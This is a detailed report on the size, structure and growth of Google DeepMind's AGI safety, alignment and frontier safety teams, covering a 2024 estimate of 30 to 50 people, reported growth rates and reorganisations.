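# How many people work on AGI safety, alignment and frontier safety at Google DeepMind

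## The teams and what it means to count them

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. It builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. It is also trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. It employs several thousand people. Some of them work on keeping AI systems safe, but Google doesn't regularly publish how many. The best-known figure, 30 to 50 people in August 2024, covers only the teams that deal with the most severe risks. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes what those teams had been doing but gives no headcount.

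Google DeepMind took its present form on 20 April 2023, when the two leading AI research groups at Alphabet, Google's parent company, merged. They were DeepMind, a London company started in 2010 that Google bought in 2014, and the Brain team, part of Google Research. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported the merger as an attempt to keep Google from falling behind in the AI race. DeepMind had made its name with AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but colleagues elsewhere in the company tended to see it as a place for ideas without direct use in products. Google Research had produced the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. In *Google DeepMind*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and DeepMind's, Demis Hassabis, gave staff a reason for the merger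 besides speed, presenting the new unit as a way to build more capable systems more safely.

Staff figures from before the April 2023 merger describe a different and smaller organisation. The merger also left out some relevant people, because Google Research at first kept its work on responsible AI. The organisation's boundaries have kept changing. In August 2026, Hassabis became chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the running of the laboratory. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) describes Kavukcuoglu's remit as Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. "Google DeepMind staff" therefore includes many people who make products, and a safety team's share of the total depends partly on their number.

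People ask about the size of the safety teams mostly because they take it as a sign of a company's priorities, since employing researchers costs more than making public statements about safety. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate for the AI companies and suggested that everyone whose job is to make the technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She thought the investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems.

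In early 2025, Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers considered themselves far shorter of people than of computing power, so headcount was a fair guide to how much they could do. It was a poorer guide to their influence, because a large team can be ignored and a small one can write rules for a very large company, as this team did when it led the work on Google's policy for severe AI risks.

The number also goes into estimates of the whole field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) adds up the staff of many organisations and estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical AI safety, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The gap between 30 and 50 people at one laboratory hardly matters to such a total, because 20 people are about 3% of the technical figure, which is surely less than the error in the rest of the estimate. The gap is large when comparing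 Google DeepMind with a rival, because 50 is two-thirds more than 30.

### The groups

The group that most people have in mind is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, or ASAT. Rohin Shah leads it, and Shah and Farquhar describe it as the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or ruin its future for good. ASAT grew up around two themes:

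- AGI Alignment is the study of how to make very capable AI do what people intend. It includes methods that help human overseers judge work they could not check alone, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model.
- Frontier Safety is the work of testing models for severe risks, such as the ability to help with serious cyberattacks, and preparing defences in advance. It centres on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds to them. Many teams across Google now share this work with ASAT.

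Gemini Safety works on the models that Google is releasing now, training them to behave safely and running automated attacks on them to find weak points.

The AI responsibility team had about 90 people when Google moved it from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in 2026. Its members tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

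Trust and Safety, a central Google team outside Google DeepMind, also tests AI systems. It had already absorbed some of the company's responsibility staff by April 2024, when Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Google was putting more money into the team's testing.

These names are easy to mix up. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) uses "AI safety team" in its headline for the 90-person group, but describes it as a responsibility team in the article. This group is separate from the AGI safety staff, although its tests for biological and chemical dangers overlap in subject with Frontier Safety. A reader who took the headline at face value and remembered the 30 to 50 figure might well conclude that Google DeepMind's AGI safety staff had doubled or tripled in two years and then moved into global affairs.

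### Headcount, effort and boundaries

A headcount is the number of people a unit employs on a given date, regardless of how much of their time goes to the work in question. A full-time equivalent measures effort, so two people who each give half their time count as one. The two measures differ when people split their time between jobs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses full-time equivalents, while a researcher answering a question about team size, or a reporter describing a reorganisation, will normally count people. Anyone who adds such a headcount to the field total assumes that everyone counted works on safety full time.

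A count also needs a boundary, a rule that decides which people to include. The choice of boundary affects the total more than anything else, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a laboratory and its parent company have ten people whose work relates to AI safety. Five belong to the laboratory's AGI safety team, where three study alignment and two test models for dangerous capabilities. Another three work in a product group and spend all their time training the current model to refuse harmful requests. The remaining two are security engineers elsewhere in the company, and each spends half the week building monitors that check AI agents for signs of sabotage.

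| Boundary | Headcount | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the AGI safety team | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone who works on severe risks, in any team | 7 | 6 |
| Everyone who works on the safety of AI | 10 | 9 |

All three boundaries are defensible. Someone deciding whether to join the AGI safety team wants to know that it has five members. Someone who wants catastrophes prevented, by whichever department, should also count the two security engineers. A company that tells a legislator it has ten people on AI safety is telling the truth, though the legislator may have different work in mind. It helps to know who is counting, because a laboratory's critics have a motive to draw the boundary narrowly and its press office has a motive to draw it widely. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, Google responded to worries about its 2026 reorganisation by saying that many teams across the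 company work on AI safety and responsibility, which is the boundary in the bottom row.

The invented security engineers have real counterparts. Shah and Farquhar say ASAT has worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring systems into the AI agents that the company uses internally. A count of "AGI safety staff" could include those colleagues or leave them out. In early 2025 ASAT also had a small group of engineers who maintained computing tools for its researchers. They were part of the team but did not necessarily do safety research, so an organisation chart would include them, while a tally of researchers might not.

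Some people who do this work are not employees. Over the year to early 2025, around ten ASAT members supervised about 50 outside researchers, who produced some 25 papers. Shah and Farquhar say the team advised on more than 70 pieces of external work over two years. A headcount of employees excludes all these outside researchers under any of the three boundaries, but a list of names taken from the team's papers could easily include them.

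Headcount is also a less stable measure of capacity than it used to be. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, tell applicants that an engineer's productivity with strong coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, is mostly what matters. They allow these agents in every engineering interview and expect most candidates who decline to use them to fail. If the tools help as much as that implies, forty people in 2026 can do more work than forty people could in 2024, so comparing headcounts between those years will understate how much the team's capacity has grown. Full-time equivalents do not solve this problem, because they measure hours of human work rather than output.

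### Size and growth

A team's growth rate shows how much its size changed over a period, but not how many people it had on a particular day. Growth of 40% could take a team from 10 people to 14, or from 100 to 140. This matters for Google DeepMind because its AGI safety researchers have at times published growth rates without staff numbers.

Growth can also be gross, which counts everyone who joins, or net, which subtracts everyone who leaves. If the five-person team in the example hires three people during a year and loses two, its gross growth is 60%, but it ends the year with six members, a net growth of 20%. Job advertisements and announcements by new recruits are evidence about the gross figure. Departures tend to get less publicity, so an outsider who follows the arrivals will usually overestimate the team's net growth.

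At Google DeepMind, the gap between hiring and staff growth has widened. Fortune (2026) reported data from a firm called Zeki showing that hires per departure among the laboratory's researchers and advanced engineers fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. To grow by ten people, a group would need about 11 hires at the earlier ratio but 20 at the later one, because ten people would leave in the meantime. Zeki's figures cover the whole laboratory and may not hold for ASAT, which is small enough that a handful of resignations would change its ratio a great deal. They are still a good reason not to assume that a round of safety hiring adds the same number of people to the safety staff.

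Reorganisations can also change a count without anyone being hired or resigning. If the company in the example moves its three product-group trainers into the AGI safety team, that team grows by 60%, from five members to eight, while the number of people working on safety stays at ten. In April 2024 Pichai announced the transfer of Google Research's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind, which would have raised any count of the laboratory's safety and responsibility staff taken shortly afterwards. The transfer of the 90-person responsibility team out of Google DeepMind in 2026 would have lowered the count, although those 90 people still worked for Google.

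## What the team's own researchers have said about its size

Between 2022 and 2026, Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers wrote two long summaries of their work and at least three recruiting posts, and Rohin Shah gave two long podcast interviews. The only known figure for the team's size from these sources is 30 to 50 people, which a researcher gave in August 2024 in reply to a reader's question. Their other remarks about size are adjectives, comparisons or incidental details, but they help to show whom that range covers and how much the team has changed since.

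### 2022 and 2023

In May 2022, before the merger with Google Brain, DeepMind had two alignment teams. Shah and Irving (2022) invited applications to both in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, but did not say how many people worked on either. The Alignment Team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes, and ran many small projects at once. The Scalable Alignment Team tried to make the most promising methods work on the strongest models, and ran fewer, more focused projects. According to the post, over 100 people attended an alignment workshop, but they were colleagues from elsewhere in DeepMind.

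Applicants commenting on *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* asked about remote work, visas, the coding interview and whether a researcher's pay would cover a flat near the office, but not about the size of the teams. One of the researchers answering them admitted to having fallen behind on the initial applications. If researchers were doing the first screening themselves, the teams were probably not very large, but one comment is weak evidence for this.

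*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, also from 2022, is firmer evidence. It reports what eight members of the Alignment Team thought of a list of arguments that AGI will end in catastrophe. Those eight were only some of the team, so it had at least nine members. That count excludes the Scalable Alignment Team, whose size at the time is unknown.

In March 2023, a month before the merger, *DeepMind alignment team's strategy* named the people leading each strand of work. Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment. Shah led Alignment, and four colleagues ran strands within it: Mary Phuong (tests of what models are capable of), Vladimir Mikulik (interpretability), Tom Everitt (causal models of AI agents) and Victoria Krakovna (outreach to the rest of DeepMind). The overview also listed Strategy and Governance among the three most relevant teams, and noted that it left out other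 people at DeepMind who did relevant work. A headcount based on that list would have included policy researchers, and might well have differed from a count of the two alignment teams alone.

Shah came closest to giving a number that June, in the interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He said he was building and leading one of DeepMind's two safety-focused teams, managing "a few reports" and advising on many projects. "Reports" covers only people who answered directly to him, and not anyone on the team who answered to someone else, such as one of the strand leaders, so the phrase gives little indication of the whole team's size.

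Shah said more about what limited growth. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a lab could put thousands of people on this work, Shah thought it could for simple jobs, such as hunting for inputs that make a model misbehave, but that research was much harder to scale up. The shortage was of people able to lead a project or build a team, which can keep a team understaffed for years while it grows slowly. Shah expected DeepMind to be extremely excited to hire such people.

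### The exchange of August 2024

By 2024 the two alignment teams had evolved into ASAT. On 20 August 2024, Shah published *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. The post introduced ASAT to outsiders and summarised about a year and a half of its research. Anca Dragan led the wider safety organisation to which ASAT belonged. The post described the team as small and reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in 2024 up to that date, but did not give its headcount.

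A reader quoted those growth percentages in a comment and asked for the current size of the AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety teams. The writer replied that it depended "fairly significantly" on where one drew the boundaries, and that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible. For the growth rates, the writer had picked one specific but arbitrary boundary and expected other boundaries to give similar percentages. The writer added that the range did not include everyone working on safety, leaving out, for example, people working on present-day safety and adversarial robustness.

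The person who replied had calculated the summary's growth rates, so was very likely one of its three authors. The most likely by far is Shah, who published the summary and answered other questions beneath it. All three were senior enough to know who was on the team, but the figure was given in a forum reply to one curious reader and doesn't have the authority of a company statement.

The range covers only AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, the two groups the reader asked about. If the reader had asked how many people at Google DeepMind worked on AI safety, the researcher would have had to give a larger number.

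How much larger depends on how many people work in the two excluded areas, present-day safety and adversarial robustness. Present-day safety concerns harm that current products could do now. In a later interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah said that before any launch Google DeepMind checks, among other things, whether a model will help someone write a suicide note and whether it will incite violence. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave properly when somebody is deliberately trying to trick it. Much of that work would also matter for more powerful systems, so another researcher might have counted it. The reply did not include numbers for either group, so the 2024 range is only a minimum for Google DeepMind's safety staff as a whole.

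The range of 30 to 50 reflects uncertainty about which people to count. The writer could presumably have named everyone concerned, but two people with the same staff list could have arrived at 30 and 50 without either making a mistake. The range is therefore not a margin of error around 40, and the midpoint is no more likely to be right than the other numbers in it. Narrowing the range would have required a stricter definition of who belonged, rather than better information about the staff.

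The reply did not identify the 20 or so people who were counted under some definitions but not others. Other answers in the same discussion suggest how such cases arise. When a reader suspected that the team was neglecting practical defences that could be tried on current models, a researcher answered that Google DeepMind did a lot of this work, mostly in other teams, and that ASAT had also contributed. In another answer, a team member conceded that there was no sharp line between ASAT and Gemini Safety. Several ASAT projects and most Gemini Safety projects aimed at methods that could be tested immediately.

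The disputed 20 may include people whose projects would have fitted in either group, interns, and engineers who maintain tools for the researchers. Senior people with several jobs are also hard to classify. Dragan, for example, was on ASAT's leadership team but also ran the organisation above it. These are guesses, but 20 borderline cases would not be surprising for a team embedded in a laboratory of several thousand people.

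### Remarks since then

ASAT advertised for researchers and engineers in February 2025, six months after the exchange, and again gave no headcount. It told applicants that it was small relative to Google but that its approach to AGI safety applied across the whole company. Almost any team is small relative to Google, so the description would have been equally true of 30 people or 300.

The team also compared its size with its rivals' at the start of 2025. It thought that Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team, and that OpenAI's had varied drastically but had probably been about the same size as Google DeepMind's before people began to leave. ASAT's researchers hedged these comparisons because they were estimating the other companies' numbers from outside. They were also arguing that ASAT got at least as much done per person as its competitors, and a smaller team helps that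 argument. The comparison gives no ratio, so it can't be combined with the 30 to 50 range to calculate a figure for Anthropic.

The team was far shorter of people than of computing power. It roughly estimated that, for increases of up to 25%, adding a given percentage of staff would do about ten times as much good as adding the same percentage of computing power. Beyond 25%, an extra person could do more harm than good if the team grew quickly enough. If the team still had between 30 and 50 members, a 25% increase would have meant 8 to 12 more people. That is a small number for a company as rich as Google, and it suggests that the team did not want to double in size quickly, even with the funding to do so.

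A shortage of people shows only that the team had more useful work than its staff could do, which could be true of a team of any size. It was also natural to mention the shortage to applicants, since it suggested that each of them would make a difference.

Wiblin interviewed Shah again on 4 December 2025, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Near the end, Wiblin said that Anthropic seemed to be hiring "hand over fist" and that OpenAI always had a lot of vacancies, and asked whether Google DeepMind was in a similar situation. Shah said it was hiring quite a bit less than either company at that point. The opening Shah described on the team itself was for an engineer to run tests for dangerous capabilities and write the reports on them.

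Shah's answer was about the rate of hiring, so it doesn't establish the team's size. It does make it less likely that the gap with Anthropic was closing at the end of 2025, unless Anthropic was losing people very fast. Shah also encouraged listeners to look beyond the team to Google DeepMind's security team, which was recruiting engineers for AI control, meaning work to prevent an AI system from doing damage even if its goals turn out to be bad. Shah expected control to be the main argument in the medium term that Gemini was safe against loss of control. The engineers would work closely with ASAT but not belong to it, so a count of ASAT would not include them.

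Wiblin also mentioned in that conversation that about 30 Google DeepMind staff had put their names to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the laboratory's long position paper on the subject. That number happens to match the bottom of the 2024 range, but it doesn't measure the team's size, because an author list can include people from other teams and leave out team members who didn't work on the paper.

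In July 2026 ASAT published another summary and another recruiting post, on or around the same day, and neither gives a team size or growth rate. Shah and Farquhar mention the expansion of Frontier Safety across Google but attach no figures to it. They were hiring in every area of the team's research, including two relatively new ones, and believed that more people would let them do more of the same kind of work. They also told applicants that the basic facts about why ASAT is a good place to work were mostly unchanged since the 2025 advertisement, but that statement concerns reasons for joining and doesn't show that the older remarks about size still apply.

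The lack of figures in the 2026 posts is only weak evidence that the team had shrunk. Shah and colleagues did not volunteer a headcount in 2024 either. They gave a range because somebody asked, and none of the first readers to comment on the 2026 posts did. The missing growth rate is more notable, since the team had reported one in 2024. Slower growth would explain the omission, but so would the spread of Frontier Safety through the company, which makes it hard to say whose growth to measure.

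Shah's general views may also explain why the 2026 posts give no staff count. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he objected to judging AI companies by costs and inputs, such as the hours they spend examining a model, because this rewards them for looking careful. He would rather people asked whether a company runs the right tests, reports the results to governments and plans for future risks. Headcount is also an input. Shah described Google as "very paranoid" about anything it says it is doing, for fear of not being able to keep it up. A researcher with his views at such a cautious company has little reason to publish a staff count. None of this establishes the actual reason, but it does make an innocent explanation easy to believe.

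### How far the range can be trusted

The August 2024 reply is credible because its writer had access to the facts, and dozens of colleagues could see the answer and would have known if it was badly wrong. A researcher trying to impress would also be unlikely to give a range that started at 30, or to point out that the boundary was arbitrary.

The researchers' figures call for caution because insiders choose whom to count and outsiders cannot check them. ASAT's researchers write partly to attract recruits, which could push a headcount either way, since a small team makes each newcomer look more valuable and a large, growing one makes the employer look more serious about safety. The team has called itself small and reported its growth in the same summary. These incentives probably affect which true number a researcher gives more than whether the number is true. Here the writer gave both ends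 of the range, which removes much of the problem.

The lack of any outside check is harder to overcome. Google DeepMind has not published a staff list for ASAT, and the reply did not include one. Shah's preferred remedy for doubts about AI companies is to let independent auditors inside and have them report what they find. He was thinking of safety tests, but an auditor would also settle this question quickly if given the names, the teams they belonged to and a written rule for deciding who counts.

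Until then, the range is good evidence that Google DeepMind had dozens of people in AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety in August 2024. The total could reach the hundreds only if it included people whom the reply left out.

The 2024 range of 30 to 50 people is too wide to measure change. If Google DeepMind announced tomorrow that 60 people worked on AGI safety, without explaining whom it had counted, that could mean anything from 20% growth to a doubling. If the 60 included people from Gemini Safety, whom the 2024 range mostly left out, the original team might even have shrunk. A comparison over time has to use the same boundary at both dates, and the reply did not define its boundaries closely enough for outsiders to reapply them.

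The range is also too old to describe the team in 2026. The team was growing quickly when the researcher gave the figure, so the figure could have been out of date within months. Since August 2024, ASAT has recruited repeatedly and lost an unknown number of people. In 2024, much of the relevant Frontier Safety work took place within ASAT, and it made sense to ask about AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety as a pair of teams. Frontier Safety is now spread across Google, so the same question would include many people who have never belonged to ASAT.

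In August 2024, 30 to 50 people worked in AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety at Google DeepMind, depending on where the boundary is drawn. That range excludes staff who worked on present-day safety or adversarial robustness. Quoting it as "Google DeepMind has 30 to 50 safety researchers" would therefore misstate both the date and who was counted.

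## The reported growth rates and what they imply

In August 2024, Shah and colleagues wrote that ASAT had grown "by 39% last year, and by 37% so far this year". ASAT has published no other growth rates. Combining these rates with the range of 30 to 50 people that a researcher gave in reply to a reader gives a rough estimate of the team's size at the start of 2023 and 2024. The percentages depend on who counts as part of the team, a boundary the same researcher called "specific but arbitrary".

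"Last year" most naturally means calendar 2023. Shah and colleagues gave no dates, but this reading fits the rest of their post, which lists work from 2023 and the first part of 2024. The phrase could also mean the twelve months up to August 2024. The two reported periods would then overlap, and the team would have grown by only about 1.5% between August and December 2023, with nearly all the growth coming after New Year. That is possible, but it would be an odd way to report it.

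The end date of the second period is easier to get wrong. The original post appeared on 20 August, but ASAT's own site has a copy headed October 2024 with the same sentence about growth. Longterm Wiki, which aggregates material on AI safety, describes the post as a picture of the group in late 2024. Anyone who starts from either page could take the 37% to cover nine or ten months. The October copy probably reuses the August sentence unchanged, since the figure would have been higher than 37% if the team had kept growing.

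### Working back to the start of 2023

A team of 30 that had grown by 37% since the start of 2024 would have had about 22 people then, and a team of 50 would have had about 36. With 39% growth during 2023, those teams would have started that year with about 16 and 26 people.

| Date | If ASAT had 30 people in August 2024 | If ASAT had 50 people in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 16 | 26 |
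| Start of 2024 | 22 | 36 |
| 20 August 2024 | 30 | 50 |
| Net gain over the whole period | 14 | 24 |

The team grew by 39% and then by 37%, so it nearly doubled in under 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90). The total growth is about 90%, more than the 76% sum of the two rates, because the 37% applied to a team that had already grown.

The net gain was roughly 6 to 10 people in 2023 and 8 to 14 in the first part of 2024. If anyone left, more people than that must have joined. Rounding in the published percentages changes the starting sizes by less than half a person.

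ASAT was probably growing faster than technical AI safety as a whole, which grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, based on the estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The team still added only a couple of dozen people at most.

The estimate fits the little that is known about 2022, since the old Alignment Team alone had at least nine members that year. But many other totals would fit too.

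A bigger uncertainty is whether the same growth rates apply at both ends of the range. The researcher expected them to be similar but does not seem to have calculated them for other definitions of the team. Suppose 30 people clearly belonged to the team in August 2024 and another 20 were borderline cases. If the core group had grown from 22 to 30 since January while the borderline group stayed at 20, the core group would have grown by 36%, close to the published rate, but the two groups together would have grown from 42 to 50, or only 19%. The table's figure of 36 people at the start of 2024 would then be six too low. The estimates for a team of 50 therefore depend on the assumption that its borderline members increased as quickly as its core.

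### Checking for whole numbers

Because headcount is a whole number, only some team sizes could have grown by exactly 39% and then 37%, and they can all be tested.

The candidate team sizes for the start of 2024 range from 22 to 36 people. Only three of them allow growth that rounds to 37%: 27 people growing to 37, 30 to 41, and 35 to 48. A team of 28, for example, doesn't fit, because growing to 38 would be a 36% rise and growing to 39 would be a 39% rise.

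Each of those three team sizes must also fit 39% growth during 2023, and none does. A team of 27 would have grown by 42% from 19 people or by 35% from 20. A team of 30 would have grown by 43% from 21 people or by 36% from 22. A team of 35 comes closest, since it would have grown by exactly 40% from 25.

With ordinary rounding, then, no sequence of whole numbers ending between 30 and 50 matches both percentages. These come nearest:

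| Start of 2023 | Start of 2024 | August 2024 | Growth in 2023 | Growth in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 32 | 44 | 39.1% | 37.5% |
| 25 | 35 | 48 | 40.0% | 37.1% |
| 18 | 25 | 34 | 38.9% | 36.0% |

The first row is the best fit. Most people would round 37.5% up to 38%, but someone who dropped the decimals would write 37%, and in that case 23, 32 and 44 is the only sequence in the range that works.

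The evidence is too thin to conclude that ASAT had 44 people in August 2024. By a rough calculation, two growth rates picked at random from between 30% and 49% would match some sequence of whole-number headcounts in this range nearly half the time. The check also assumes that the percentages describe a group of between 30 and 50 people, which is likely but which the researcher did not say.

The result would also no longer hold if the writer counted someone who split their time between two teams as half a person. Four sequences would then match both percentages with ordinary rounding, ending at 31.5, 39, 46.5 and 48.5 people, which covers most of the range.

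The check also assumes that the team was the same size at the end of the first period as at the start of the second. That would be wrong if the writer used a December staff list for one percentage and a late January list for the other, and two people joined in between. It would also be wrong if the definition of the team changed, for instance if the writer included some Frontier Safety staff in the later counts but not the earlier ones. Without that assumption, the team could also have had 37, 41 or 48 people in August 2024. So 44 is a reasonable number to use in an example, but it doesn't narrow the published range.

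### Growth without hiring

Some or all of the growth could have come from transfers. A team of 23 would grow by 39%, to 32 people, if nine colleagues joined from elsewhere in the laboratory and it hired nobody.

Such a transfer doesn't increase the number of people doing the work if the nine were already doing it under another manager. The researcher did not say whether the percentages measured ASAT's membership or everyone doing that kind of work.

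The merger with Google Brain, the formation of ASAT from two older teams and the arrival of Google's Responsible AI teams all created opportunities for transfers during the period the percentages cover, but they don't show that anyone from Brain or Responsible AI joined ASAT.

Merging teams could make ASAT's headcount jump without adding anyone to Google DeepMind's work on AI risk. This would have happened if Google DeepMind had merged Allan Dafoe's governance team into ASAT. Dafoe was one of ASAT's four leaders in 2024, but in early 2025, when Shah roughly compared Google's spending on technical AGI safety with that of a large charitable funder, he left Dafoe's governance team out of the Google side.

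A reorganisation can change headcount more than several years of hiring. In 2026, DIGITIMES reported the move of the 90-person responsibility team, which was roughly four to six times as large as ASAT's estimated net gain between January 2023 and August 2024.

ASAT's public statements do not divide its growth into new hires and transfers. The team was interested in recruiting, so hiring probably accounts for a good part of the increase. Still, the missing breakdown matters more than the difference between 37% and 38% growth for judging whether Google was putting more people on AGI safety.

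### Turning eight months into a year

The 39% growth covers all of 2023, while the 37% covers less than eight months of 2024. At a constant monthly rate within each period, that is about 2.8% a month in 2023 and 4.2% a month in 2024.

The later rate of 37% covers the 233 days from the start of 2024 to 20 August. If the team kept growing by the same percentage each day, its growth factor for the full 366-day year would be 1.37 raised to the power of 366/233, which is 1.64, or growth of 64%. At that rate, a team that went from 32 people in January to 44 in August would have reached 52 by the end of December. The result is sensitive to the end date. If the 37% covered nine or nine and a half months, as the October heading might suggest, the annual rate would be about 50%.

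Even with the right date, 64% is a poor forecast, because teams like ASAT tend to hire in batches. In early 2025 the team accepted applications until at least the end of February and said it would probably not hold another public round that year. It planned to hire mostly engineers from the first batch and to draw on the same pool of applications later. It also welcomed people who could not start until the second half of the year. If 2024 followed a similar pattern, many of that year's recruits might have arrived before August, and extrapolating to December would assume a second group of recruits who did not arrive.

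The headcounts are also small, so a few hires can noticeably change the growth rate. In the example of 32 people growing to 44, growth for the year would be 37% with no net arrivals in autumn and 50% with four. The rate also depends on when people start. Someone who accepted an offer in November 2023 and started in January would have counted towards growth in 2024, although the decision to hire them was made in 2023. Farquhar and Shah say that hiring usually takes at least a couple of months, so cases like this are likely.

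ASAT also had a reason not to keep growing so quickly, because Shah worried that adding more than 25% in a short time could backfire. A manager with that worry is unlikely to plan for 64% growth year after year, although a year may not count as a short time and the team had just grown by 37% in under eight months without publicly expressing regret.

### Scenarios for August 2026

No newer growth rate is available, since Shah and Farquhar gave none in July 2026. In its early 2025 recruitment advertisement, ASAT said that DeepMind had had an AGI safety team since 2016 and had continually supported its growth, but did not say how fast the team had grown.

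Any figure for August 2026 that starts from the 2024 range is therefore a scenario based on an assumed growth rate. The scenarios below keep the 2024 boundary and apply the same rate in both years.

| Assumed growth per year since August 2024 | A team of 30 becomes | A team of 50 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 |
| 15% | 40 | 66 |
| 37% | 56 | 94 |
| 64% | 81 | 134 |

The 15% rate is an arbitrary example of slower growth. The 37% row uses the last published figure but spreads it over a full year, so it assumes a slowdown from early 2024. The 64% row assumes the early-2024 pace continued for another two years. The team could also have shrunk. A net loss of five people would leave it with 25 to 45.

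The fastest scenario looks very unlikely because it requires a net gain of 51 to 84 people, and Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic and OpenAI. That leaves room for healthy growth, but hardly for that much.

In the 37% scenario, the team would gain 26 people over two years if it started at 30, or 44 if it started at 50. In the same conversation, Shah told 80,000 Hours that there were "a couple of roles open", some of them in other teams. If ASAT itself always had two openings and took two months to fill each one, it would hire about 12 people a year, or 24 over two years. If nobody left, that would be almost enough for the team of 30, but a team of 50 would reach only 74, well short of the 94 that 37% annual growth would produce.

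This estimate is crude because one advertised role can lead to several hires, and a single month may not be typical of two years. Departures would also lower the result. Fortune reported about two hires for each departure across the whole laboratory in the third quarter of 2026. If that ratio applied to ASAT throughout the two years, 24 hires would mean a net gain of 12. A team of 30 would then have grown to 42 and a team of 50 to 62, close to the 15% row.

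Counting job advertisements is unlikely to settle the matter, because they are becoming a worse guide to hiring. Shah said the team was less likely to use open calls in future because they drew so many applications written with AI that screening had become tiresome. It was collecting expressions of interest so that it could contact people when roles came up, which could let it grow without advertising much. ASAT made another open call in July 2026, for several roles across all its research areas, but most people who applied then would have been too late to join by August.

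Annual growth of between zero and 37% therefore seems most likely, and the lower half of that range fits better with what Shah said about hiring.

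## Where alignment, frontier safety and Gemini safety begin and end

Google DeepMind has rearranged its safety teams several times since DeepMind set up its first AGI safety team in 2016. By May 2022, DeepMind's Technical AGI Safety unit included the Alignment Team and the Scalable Alignment Team. The Alignment Team started a project only if someone could explain how it would reduce existential risk. The Scalable Alignment Team had a wider aim, which was to remove subtle biases, factual errors and deceptive behaviour from AI systems, and it welcomed applicants who were mainly worried about harm from existing language models. Even then, a count of people working on existential risk could have left out part of the AGI safety unit.

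In February 2024, Google DeepMind announced a larger organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, led by Anca Dragan, who is also a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. By August, the two older teams had become ASAT, which was part of Dragan's organisation along with at least two other groups, Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment. Shah and colleagues describe Voices of All in Alignment as working on alignment techniques for a world where people hold different values and viewpoints.

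The AGI Safety and Alignment team (ASAT) was part of an organisation with an easily confused name, AI Safety and Alignment, which also included Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment. The range of 30 to 50 people refers only to the team. Searching for staff with "alignment" in their job descriptions wouldn't help much, because it would include Voices of All in Alignment and could miss the Frontier Safety half of ASAT.

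### Three descriptions of ASAT

ASAT's researchers described the team in August 2024, in their February 2025 recruitment advertisement and in two posts in July 2026.

| | August 2024 | February 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of ASAT | AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety | The same two, plus a small engineering team that supports researchers | Seven research areas, including Frontier Safety |
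| Named leaders | Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Shane Legg as executive sponsor | The same five people | Rohin Shah |
| Related work outside ASAT | Gemini Safety, Voices of All in Alignment, ethics and responsibility teams | Gemini Safety, Dafoe's governance team, teams working on robustness and on training models with human feedback | Gemini teams, security teams, many teams contributing to Frontier Safety |

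Much of the change from two parts to seven is in presentation. Shah and Farquhar give separate headings to interpretability, oversight and the study of cause and effect in AI agents, which were all part of AGI Alignment in 2024. But Deep Alignment, which tries to improve the alignment of current Gemini models in ways that will carry over to later ones, is relatively new. Farquhar and Shah say stress testing is too.

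The number of research areas is a poor guide to the number of people. In 2025 ASAT formed a subteam called Applied Interpretability to make released models safer using information from inside them. Arthur Conmy ran it within Neel Nanda's interpretability team, and applicants learned that it would start with just Conmy and the new recruit. An estimate of ASAT's size that assumed six people per subteam would have overstated this one's starting staff by a factor of three.

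Sources also disagree about whether Frontier Safety, one of ASAT's two original halves, belongs to ASAT. In December 2025 g-leech (2025), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, sketched the structure with Frontier Safety beside ASAT instead of inside it, and divided Frontier Safety into Risk Assessment, Mitigations and Loss of Control. But Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind*, online in April 2026, placed the Loss of Control team within ASAT. The advertisement is better evidence of who reports to whom because it comes from the employer, while the sketch is by an outsider and cites no sources. The sketch may have used "ASAT" to mean only the AGI Alignment half.

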